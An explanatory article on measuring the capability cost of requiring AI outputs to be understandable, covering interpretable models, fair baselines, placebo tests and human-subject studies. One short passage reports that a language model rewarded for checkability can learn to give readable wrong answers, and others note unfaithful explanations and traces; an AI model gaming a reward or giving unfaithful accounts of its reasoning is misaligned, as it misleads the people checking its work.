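# The capability cost of requiring AI outputs to be understandable to people

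## What is required and what it can cost

Artificial intelligence systems score loan applications, read medical scans, play games and write solutions to mathematical problems. The people who build, buy or regulate these systems sometimes require that a person be able to understand the output, for example to follow a prediction by hand or check a solution. The capability cost of such a requirement is the performance lost, or the extra resources spent, to meet it.

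Credit scoring is one of the older cases. FICO, the American company behind a widely used credit score, trains its credit models with logistic regression, and Lipton (2016) noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the company gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up points for facts about the applicant, such as the number of late payments or the ratio of debt to credit, each with a fixed weight. It then converts the total *s* into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that every applicant starts at 2.0, a recent late payment subtracts 1.5, high debt subtracts 0.8 and long-held accounts add 0.6. An applicant with all three ends at 0.3, or a 57% chance of repayment. A loan officer can redo the sum on a calculator and tell the applicant which item lowered the score most.

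The lender gives up every pattern that separate points cannot express. A late payment may matter a lot for someone deep in debt and hardly at all for anyone else, but the sum gives it the same weight in both cases unless an analyst adds the combination as a separate item. A model made of several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, can learn such combinations from the data without an analyst's help. But it is a black box, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

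The lender has to measure how much accuracy is lost with those patterns. Developers fit a model to training data, here past loans with known outcomes, and then try it on test data, which are other past loans they kept back. Accuracy is the share of test cases the model gets right. The loss is the gap in accuracy on the test data between the point score and the unconstrained baseline, which is the best comparable system built with the same data and effort but without the requirement.

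### Four requirements under one word

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or present its workings, in terms a person understands. This definition leaves open what the person should then be able to do. Lipton thought the word had no agreed meaning, and asked anyone who claims a model is interpretable to define the term first. Estimating the capability cost requires distinguishing four abilities, because a system can have one and lack another.

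A model is simulatable, in Lipton's term, if a person could take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) and step through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, still uses the category and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they qualify. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes a list of three if-then rules that predicts, from age and the number of past crimes, whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can apply the list in seconds but cannot check the prediction at the hearing, because any new arrest would come later.

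Checkability means that a weaker checker accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones, whether or not it can follow how the model produced them. For example, a neural network can outline the chambers of the heart on a scan using layers of simple arithmetic, often with millions of parameters. Nobody can redo that arithmetic by hand, but a cardiologist can lay the outline over the scan and correct any errors. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue strongly for models that people can follow, but they say interpretability is probably unnecessary for this task.

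Other people want to know what an output is based on. For images, they usually use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture where a change would most affect the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The viewer learns which pixels mattered but still cannot work out which label the network will choose. Lipton describes a related idea, decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have a plain meaning of its own. The point score has this property, but Lipton warns that such meanings are fragile. For example, the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

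Finally, someone may require that the output resemble what a person would have produced. A chess program trained to predict human moves, called an imitation policy, will play moves that look familiar to a club player, but its reasons stay inside a neural network. Explanations can also seem human without showing how the system works. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. These explanations sound like a player's but may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what produced the action. NIST (2021), the American standards institute, therefore treats being understandable and being correct about the system's process as separate principles of explanation. Lipton observes that people, too, have none of the transparency that critics ask of models, and that how we decide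 and how we explain our decisions may be distinct processes.

These distinctions affect how much capability is lost. A hospital that required the outline of the heart to be computable by hand would probably lose most of the network's accuracy, and no cardiologist needs to do that computation. Doshi-Velez and Kim note more broadly that systems that sort mail by postal code or help aircraft avoid collisions run without explanations, either because errors do little harm or because long use has validated the system. They argue that explanation is needed for problems whose goals nobody has managed to write down completely, such as fairness in lending.

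### Where the cost comes from

Rudin and colleagues write the training of an interpretable model as one formula, which in shortened notation is:

$$\min_{f \in M} \; \big[\, L(f) + C\,P(f) \,\big]$$

Training picks, from the set *M* of models that meet the interpretability constraint, the model *f* with the smallest total *L*(*f*) + *C* · *P*(*f*). *L*(*f*) is the average loss, a measure of the model's error on the training examples. *P*(*f*) is a penalty that grows as the model gets harder to understand, and *C* sets how much the penalty counts. The constraint and the penalty reduce accuracy in different ways.

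The constraint removes candidates. If the lender allows only point scores, the model with the lowest error may simply not be in the permitted set. The same happens when the restriction falls on outputs. A chess program that may play only humanlike moves has to pass over the winning move whenever no human would find it. Strength in chess is usually counted in Elo points, after the physicist Arpad Elo. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

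$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises that to 0.64, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. If a restriction lowers a program's rating by 200 points, its expected score against the unrestricted version falls from 0.5 to about 0.24.

The penalty keeps every candidate available but makes training balance performance against understandability. Suppose the penalty counts the leaves of a decision tree (its end points) and the weight *C* is 0.01. Training then keeps an extra leaf only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01, so it drops one that would lower the loss by only 0.005. Raising *C* step by step traces out a frontier, the curve of the best performance available at each level of understandability.

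The same conflict occurs in language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce text from a large body of writing. Developers often refine them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward combines correctness with ease of checking, the model can learn to give a readable wrong answer instead of a correct one that is hard to read.

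The remaining burden is extra work, which can arise even when accuracy doesn't fall. Rudin and colleagues give several reasons why an interpretable model may take more effort than a black box. Finding the best model that satisfies the constraint can be a hard computing problem. Reading the model tends to reveal faults in the data that someone must then fix. Developers may also go through several rounds with experts in the field before they know which form of interpretability they want. Faster computers have made the computing problem much easier. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) reports that finding accurate small trees now takes seconds or minutes, even on large datasets.

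Explaining a black-box model after the fact takes extra work but leaves its predictive performance intact, which Lipton counts as an advantage. Rudin objects that such explanations give people a weaker understanding. An explanation that matches the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and one that matched it on every case, by the same computation, would make the black box unnecessary. The approach preserves accuracy because it leaves the original model unchanged, so that model is no easier to follow.

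### Why the cost can be zero or negative

Restricting which models are allowed cannot improve the best fit to the training data, because every permitted model was already available, but it may worsen the fit only slightly. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) considers predicting an outcome from the best five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and in general many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. If a restriction rules out the best choice but leaves one of these, the loss in fit is negligible.

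Requiring a model to be understandable may either lower or raise its accuracy on test data. A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it learns accidents of the training examples that do not recur in new ones. A restriction that keeps the model from learning those accidents raises its test accuracy. How often this happens depends on what the baseline's developers have already done to prevent overfitting, and good modern methods do a lot to prevent it. Breiman's favourite method, the random forest, combines the votes of 50 or 100 randomly varied trees on each case, and it makes fewer errors on new data than a single tree despite being far more complex.

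People can also find errors in the data by interpreting a model. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. By interpreting its models, the team found mistakes in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved performance significantly. This is a participant's account of one project, and a team with a black box might have caught some of the same mistakes in other ways. Still, a modest correction to the data would make more difference than a 1% gap between algorithms.

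Test accuracy can miss a benefit of having a model people can understand. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Someone who can read the model can spot the asthma term and remove it. Removing it would probably lower accuracy on test data from the same hospitals, where the pattern still holds, even though the model would be safer to use.

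### How the trade-off became received opinion

Breiman took the pessimistic view in an essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling, writing that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F and an A+. He supported these grades with test errors on ten datasets. The difference was small on diabetes cases, where the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time and the single tree 25.3%, but larger on handwritten digits, where the figures were 6.2% and 17.1%. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model later.

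Better methods existed on both sides of that comparison. The single trees came from CART, a 1984 method that uses rules of thumb to choose the questions in a tree, and Rudin complains that Breiman treated CART's performance as that of decision trees in general. A better tree would narrow the gap. On the digits, however, Breiman also reports an error of 4.1% for another black-box method, the support vector machine, and comparing the single tree with that method would widen the gap.

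Fifteen years later, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, treated the claim as a planning assumption when it launched a programme on explainable AI. It issued a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), which refers to an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The next day the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed bidders a chart that plotted more than a dozen techniques by accuracy and explainability (Gunning, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016). The slide is labelled "notional", and Rudin has since criticised the chart for not being based on data. The chart was meant to attract work that would make models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

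The word "tax" came from research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment, and these distinctions mostly apply to understandability too. Researchers who train language models to write checkable solutions have since adapted the phrase, using "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it has to learn to be checkable as well as correct. The metaphor is a little misleading, because requiring understandable outputs can also improve performance.

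## How to set up a fair comparison

The capability cost is the difference in performance between a system that must produce understandable outputs and one without that constraint, so a fault in either system changes the estimate. The estimate will be too low if the unconstrained baseline is weak, and too high if the constrained system is untuned. Most of these faults arise before anyone runs a test, so the order of the work matters.

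### The requirement and the baseline

The analyst first writes down who must be able to do what with the output. For the lender, the requirement might be that a loan officer can recompute any score within five minutes and name the item that lowered it most. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) ask practitioners to state such goals in detail before any analysis, and note that many still don't. If the requirement isn't set in advance, developers can settle on whatever definition their finished model happens to meet. The estimated loss of capability is then too low, because the model was held to an easier requirement than the one the buyer needs. A requirement stricter than the buyer needs makes the estimate too high.

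The next choice is the unconstrained baseline, and researchers in computational physics have often picked one that is too weak. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve fluid equations faster. Of the 76 articles they found that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. When they reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. These articles were about speed, but developers of interpretable models have the same incentive to put their effort into the system they are proposing.

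McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison, and both also apply when comparing AI systems with and without a requirement that people can understand their outputs. The baseline must be an efficient method for the problem, and the methods must be compared at either equal accuracy or equal running time. A slow, very accurate solver can run faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer, so a speed comparison at unequal accuracy means little.

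A comparison can also make the baseline look too strong. An analyst who tries twenty black boxes and keeps the one with the best test score has partly selected for luck, which exaggerates the capability lost by requiring understandable outputs. Molnar and colleagues recommend nested resampling, in which developers choose settings using one part of the data and measure performance on a separate part.

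### Equal data, tuning and compute

The constrained and unconstrained systems should learn from the same examples and labels, and start from the same pretrained components (networks already trained on general data). Constrained systems often get extra information. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers that must first predict named concepts and then choose a label from those. GPT-4.1 named the concepts and labelled up to 1,000 images for each, information that an ordinary classifier doesn't receive. An analyst can give the baseline the same labels or count them as an added expense, but ignoring them understates the burden of the requirement. Comparing a small interpretable model trained from scratch with a black box built on a large pretrained network creates the opposite bias, because the gap then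 includes the value of the pretraining.

Tuning, the search for good values of the settings that developers choose before training, can matter more than the difference under study. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. Developers of newer optimisers had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen and colleagues found that changing one setting in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup was about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

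Tuning either the understandable system or the unrestricted one poorly distorts the comparison. TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data, reports results for default and tuned settings separately, so readers can see how much of a gap is due to tuning. Giving both systems identical settings doesn't solve the problem. Wen and colleagues found that the best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them.

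Giving each method equal effort also requires choosing whether to measure effort in computing time or in number of trials. In the experiments of *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the search for good settings took 7.8 seconds on average for XGBoost, a standard black box made of many trees. It took 126.4 seconds for RuleFit, an interpretable method that grows a set of trees and then extracts rules from them. RuleFit would therefore get far fewer trials than XGBoost under an equal time limit, and far more computing time if the number of trials were equal. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limited the final training run to 300 seconds. A time limit is realistic for many users, but it may understate what slow methods can achieve. Either measure is defensible if the analyst reports it.

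### Strictness and uncertainty

A single constrained model shows the trade-off at only one level of strictness, so a developer can report no loss by choosing a lenient level, and a critic can report a large loss by choosing a strict one. To avoid this, the analyst varies the strictness, for example by allowing decision trees of 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves, and reports the performance at each level.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this for small language models. They forced most of a model's weights (the strengths of its connections) to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They measured understandability on 20 simple code-prediction tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it, and counted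 its connections. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

Removing more weights from a model of fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. A comparison at one model size would have shown the trade-off, but not that the whole frontier improves with model size.

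Each point on the frontier also needs an uncertainty interval. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a robot controller in simulation and ran the unmodified baseline eleven times with identical code and the same 324 trials. The success rate differed by 14.5 percentage points between the best and worst rounds, while chance alone would explain a difference of about 9 points. An analyst who ran the baseline and a constrained controller once each could have reported that the constraint substantially lowered or raised performance when it had no effect.

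For a fixed pair of models, a standard formula gives the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test cases. If both models face the same *n* cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

where *d* is the share of cases that exactly one of the two gets right and Δ is the difference in accuracy. Suppose two credit models score equally on 1,000 loans and *d* is 6%. The standard error is then 0.77 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of the same size. With separate sets of 1,000 loans and accuracy near 85%, the interval would widen to about 3.1 points either way. The formula leaves out variation between training runs, so the analyst should also train each system several times.

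### Units

The right unit depends on the decision that the estimate will inform.

| Unit | Suits | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Decisions in which each error costs about the same | Accuracy is close to 100% |
| Relative error | Very accurate systems: a fall from 98% to 97% means 50% more errors | A handful of test cases determines the ratio |
| Elo | Games with a common pool of opponents | The ratings come from different pools or time limits |
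| Extra compute at equal performance | Systems that can recover lost performance with more computing | The constrained system never reaches the baseline's level |
| Labelling and training time | Small projects, where set-up is most of the expense | The system will handle millions of cases |
| Months behind the leading systems | Policy and purchasing in fast-moving fields | The pace of progress changes |

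Researchers already describe other capability gaps in months. According to *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading systems by a year or less. Epoch AI also combines benchmark results into a single capability index, and the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a constrained system 7 points below the leaders is about six months behind.

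If training starts from an existing model, a useful measure is the share of the training gain that the constrained system keeps:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{constrained} - \text{starting model}}{\text{unconstrained} - \text{starting model}}$$

Suppose a language model solves 60% of a set of problems before training, 80% after ordinary training, and 75% after training that also rewards readable solutions. Ordinary training gains 20 percentage points and training with the readability requirement gains 15, so the share of the gain kept is 15/20, or 75%. A share above 100% means the requirement helped, and a negative share means training under the requirement left the model worse than it started.

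The result depends heavily on the starting point. If an analyst replaced the starting model with random guessing at 10%, the same final scores would give 65/70, or 93%. De Santis and colleagues use a formula of this form to check how much of a network's performance remains when they rebuild its internal signals from a set of concepts. Their zero point is the network with those signals removed, which is a very low baseline. The share is also unstable when training barely helps, because a small error in any of the scores can then change it a lot.

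### Converting extra cost into delay

The price of AI falls quickly, so a higher cost per task can also be expressed as a delay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If prices fall *r*-fold a year and a requirement multiplies the cost per task by *k*, users of the constrained system pay today what others paid *T* months ago:

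$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

For a requirement that doubles the cost, this gives 12 × ln 2 / ln 13, or about 3.2 months.

The calculation makes several assumptions, the main one being that the constrained system's price falls as fast as the unconstrained system's. If it falls only 5-fold a year, then after one year the constrained system costs 5.2 times as much as the unconstrained one instead of twice as much, and the delay grows from 3.2 months to 7.7. The calculation also assumes that the constrained system can reach the same score. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models of similar capability, which would be a delay of 22 to 32 months by the formula. But they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the level of the leading systems, in which case any delay the formula gives would be wrong.

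The rate at which AI prices fall is also uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later, so a doubled cost could mean a delay of 1.9 to 5.4 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, which gives 3.6 to 5.2 months. The quality-adjusted price index in Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fell only about 2.1-fold a year, which gives more than 11 months. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because the amount of text reasoning models used per task grew faster than the price of text fell. For a buyer whose price per task isn't falling, the formula gives no finite delay. The formula also applies only to spending that falls with AI prices. The hours people spend checking outputs don't fall with those prices, so the estimate should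 count them as hours.

### The placebo test

A constrained system can match the baseline without using the constraint as its designers intended. To check for this, the analyst replaces the meaningful constraint with a meaningless placebo of the same size, keeps everything else the same and trains again. The analyst then compares the scores of the unconstrained system (*U*), the system with the meaningful constraint (*M*) and the system with the placebo (*P*). *U* − *P* is the capability lost to a constraint of that size, whatever its content. *P* − *M* is the further loss from making the content meaningful, and it is negative if the meaning helps.

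If all three scores are close, the constraint may not be restricting much. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), for example, image classifiers that had to work through 64 random concepts still reached 90% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. This suggests leakage, where information reaches the output through a supposedly understandable step in a form people cannot read.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a placebo test on reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. They trained small models to find paths through mazes, some on traces from a standard search algorithm and others on traces swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the problem. The second group performed about as well as the first, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze, so good answers in this setting were no evidence that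 the trace made sense.

The result may not hold for other tasks. In grade-school mathematics, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that training on clean traces substantially improved accuracy on problems outside the range of the training examples. Even so, 31.6% of correct answers on the deepest problems reported came with an invalid trace, so a trace can help a model reach the answer without correctly showing how to get there.

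The placebo must be the same size as the real constraint. Adding worked examples to a prompt also makes it longer, and *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that only a comparison with random text of the same length can separate the effect of the examples from the effect of length. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) similarly compares labelled features inside a network with an equal number of random features that are spread across layers in the same way.

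Placebos can also serve as controls in tests of explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used two language models as judges and recorded 45.0% accuracy with no explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. Without the placebo, the whole 2.9-point rise might have been attributed to the explanation's content. None of these differences was statistically significant, with at most 240 judgments per condition.

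The measure of understandability needs a similar check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same interpretation method to a network with randomised weights. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned, and a capability-understandability frontier based on it is unreliable.

### The requirement and the method

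An experiment measures how much capability is lost with one method of making outputs understandable, and a better method may lose less. If the baseline is strong, the measured gap is therefore an upper limit, apart from noise, on the loss caused by the requirement itself. Analysts can lower this limit by testing several methods and taking the smallest gap, though they should confirm that gap on fresh data.

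It also helps to run a method with its constraint switched off. Suppose the baseline scores 90%, and the method scores 88% without its constraint and 85% with it. Two of the five lost points then come from the method's architecture or training procedure, and a better design might recover them. The other three are lost only when the constraint applies. For small decision trees, an algorithm can sometimes search the permitted trees and prove which one fits the training data best. Any remaining gap in fit is then due to the size limit.

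Gao and colleagues divide their compute penalty in a similar way but do not quantify each part. They attribute some of it to their current procedure, which leaves many neurons inactive and searches inefficiently for the connections to keep. They also argue that networks whose zero weights can fall anywhere are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. That limit applies to this form of sparsity, and they hope to do better with models that switch on only some of their parts for each input. The problem remained open as of November 2026. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that sparse training still needs much more compute and that interpretability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

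Language models trained to write solutions that a weaker model can check lost accuracy, but the experiments gave them no scratch space for working out the answer first. Some of the loss may come from the lack of scratch space.

### Reading a claim of "no trade-off"

Published claims that there is no trade-off can mean quite different things. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate but the penalty for an interpretable model was limited. It also describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. That study found, too, that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, so it is weak support for the view that a buyer can have understandable outputs for free. A reader can test such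 a claim with these questions:

1. What must a person be able to do with the output, and did the researchers test whether people could do it?
2. Is the baseline strong? If other teams report clearly better scores on the same data, it is not.
3. Did either system get extra labels, data or pretrained components?
4. How many settings, or how many hours of tuning, did each system get?
5. How strict was the requirement? If the researchers report only one level, the cost may appear at the next.
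6. Does the interval rule out the largest loss the reader could accept? "No significant difference" on a small test set often does not.
7. Would the loss look larger in another unit, such as relative error or compute?
8. Did a meaningless constraint of the same size do just as well?
9. Are the tasks as hard, and the models as large, as the ones the reader will use?
10. Do the researchers report every dataset they tried? McGreivy and Hakim found signs that negative results often go unpublished.

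## How to test whether people understand the output

A lender that gives up accuracy for an understandable model expects its loan officers to do something they couldn't do with a black box, such as predict a score or catch a mistake. If they still can't, the lender has lost accuracy for no benefit. Developers often assume the benefit because a short list of rules looks easy to follow, but several experiments with readers have failed to find it.

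### The main tests

A common test asks people to predict the system's output for a new case. Researchers run it with and without the explanation and report the difference:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

Here *A* is the share of the system's outputs that readers predict correctly. The subtraction is necessary because a reader who knows the subject can often predict an accurate system's outputs by answering the questions themselves. If a system is right on 90% of cases, an expert who always knows the right answer will predict 90% of its outputs without understanding anything about it. Choosing test cases so that the system is wrong on half of them lowers that expert's score to 50%. The test still doesn't measure whether readers would notice a bad output, because someone who can reproduce a model's calculation may accept whatever result it gives.

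To test whether people understand the output, researchers include a case that they know the system gets badly wrong and record how far readers correct it. The result depends on the error they choose, since a misplaced decimal point is easier to see than a missing feature. Readers who know that a test contains errors will also look harder than they would in their normal work. The test needs correct outputs too, so that researchers can count false alarms, because a reader who rejects everything catches every error.

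Asking people to judge correctness under a time limit suits longer outputs, such as written solutions, because a patient reader could otherwise check them by redoing the work. Researchers who trained language models to write checkable solutions gave contractors 45 seconds per solution. If the limit is too long, the test measures the reader's own skill, and if it is too short, everyone guesses. A psychology study, *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025), set its limit at 12 seconds because the fastest quarter of unhurried people had answered within that time. The average unhurried time was 20.6 seconds.

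A single accuracy figure can hide whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* (2026), people judged answers to reasoning problems. When the answers were labeled "ChatGPT", people accepted 51% of correct but counterintuitive answers and 54% of wrong answers that matched intuition. When the label was "Computer", they accepted 47% and 50%. The ChatGPT label made people more likely to accept answers but no better at telling right from wrong. If the test had contained only correct answers, the higher acceptance rate would have looked like an improvement.

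The test closest to a buyer's purpose measures whether people decide better with the system than without it. It needs results for the person alone, the system alone and the two together. It also needs results for people using a black box that makes the same predictions, because accurate predictions can improve people's decisions even if they understand none of the output. Such studies are expensive, and one that finds no gain doesn't show where people misread the output.

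### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, combined three of these tests in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Half of each group saw only the model's predictions, and half also saw its weights. For all but one apartment, every version made the same prediction, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation alone.

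In the first experiment (1,250 people), those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at predicting its output. But in an analysis the researchers added afterwards, people who saw all eight weights predicted the model's output worse than people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people followed the small, clear model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although following either would have improved their estimates. People with any model did better than people with none, but worse than the model alone.

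The planted error was the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model set far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who were given a black box. The second experiment (750 people) scaled the prices down to typical American levels and had the same result. In the third (1,000 people), participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth (800 people), those who could see the weights again corrected the mistake less, but there was no significant difference when a message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

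The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The effect of the warning fits that explanation, but the experiments covered only one linear model, one kind of mistake and untrained readers. Unlike their participants, the researchers used the large weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would misprice. An auditor with time to study a model may therefore benefit from transparency that doesn't help someone handling one case after another.

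### Schools and property tax

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues put similar questions to 168 education workers, about models that predict which students will fail, and to 168 real-estate workers, about models that pick out expensive houses for tax inspection. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some of the black boxes came with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a particular prediction. For each model, the participant predicted one output and named the most important feature.

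The researchers found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task. Participants in both surveys rated the interpretable models as more confusing. They had particular trouble with decision trees, because many assumed that the feature at the top or bottom of the diagram was the most important, despite instructions to the contrary. On the housing tree, 76 people split mainly between three features (30, 24 and 20 votes), while 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula chose the same feature.

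This evidence for black boxes is weaker than it looks. Even participants with a black box saw a ranking of the features that mattered most to the model overall, so the surveys compared two kinds of explanation. The researchers also concede that the second task was confusing, because it showed an individual student or house but asked about the model as a whole. Finally, each survey had only about 160 pairs of answers per task, so a moderate advantage for either kind of model could go unnoticed. If one participant in five got exactly one of the two predictions right (an invented figure), the formula for paired cases in the previous section gives a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points either way.

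Bell and colleagues also measured accuracy, and the best black box beat the best interpretable model by only about a point in both fields. On houses, the gap was larger among the quarter that each model ranked highest, which is all the inspectors could visit. There, 85% of the best black box's choices were correct, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. But no participant saw that black box, which was XGBoost. The random forest in the survey scored 78%, the same as the decision tree.

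### What slows readers down

People can often reach the right answer from a complicated explanation if they take longer, so a test that records only accuracy may miss the extra effort. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured both accuracy and response time. They wrote sets of if-then rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation they were given, or said whether a change to the facts would alter it. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and were included in the analysis.

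The kind of complexity affected response time more than the amount did. Each newly defined concept, such as a name for "rainy or grumpy" that later rules refer to, added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer, while each extra line of rules added about 1 second. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out each time instead of defining it once by name, the opposite of what the researchers expected. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed.

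Reading the output can take a substantial amount of staff time. At 6 seconds per case, one extra concept in a model that handles 100,000 applications a year adds about 167 hours annually. This estimate may be low for ordinary staff, because the practice questions had already removed more than half of the recruits.

### Counting rules, features and depth

Most research on interpretable models doesn't test them on people. It uses structural proxies, which count a model's parts, such as rules, features, leaves or levels of a tree. Gao and colleagues used such a proxy when they compared circuit sizes in their sparse language models. Counts are exact and easy to compute, and within one type of model, a lower count usually means the model is easier to understand. For example, a tree with 8 leaves is easier to follow than the same kind of tree with 800.

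Models of different types can have the same number of parts but take different amounts of work to follow. A reader of a balanced decision tree with eight leaves reaches a prediction by answering three questions. A linear model with eight features requires eight multiplications and a sum. A reader of a list of eight rules may finish at the first rule or the last. Even within rule sets, Lage and colleagues found that one new concept took as long to read as about six extra lines, so a measure that counts a concept and a line equally would rank explanations wrongly.

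Counting each leaf as a fixed number of features would not settle whether a tree or a linear model is easier to understand, because the answer also depends on what people are asked. In the housing survey by Bell and colleagues, people were significantly better at predicting the tree's output than the linear model's, but significantly worse at naming the tree's most important feature. A frontier that plots accuracy against number of parts is therefore meaningful only for trees alone or for linear models alone. Putting both on one chart requires a measure of what readers can do with each, such as correct predictions per minute.

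### The choice of reader

Expert readers may know enough to spot a mistake or to make the explanation unnecessary, and they are also short of time. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), clinicians who agreed with a decision tool's recommendation took a median of 38 seconds when it came with an explanation and 48 seconds when it did not. The researchers interpret the faster agreement as over-reliance. It could also be a legitimate time saving, and practice may account for some of the difference, since the first five cases had no explanation and the next five did. Distinguishing over-reliance from a legitimate saving would require planting errors to see whether the faster clinicians also accepted more bad recommendations.

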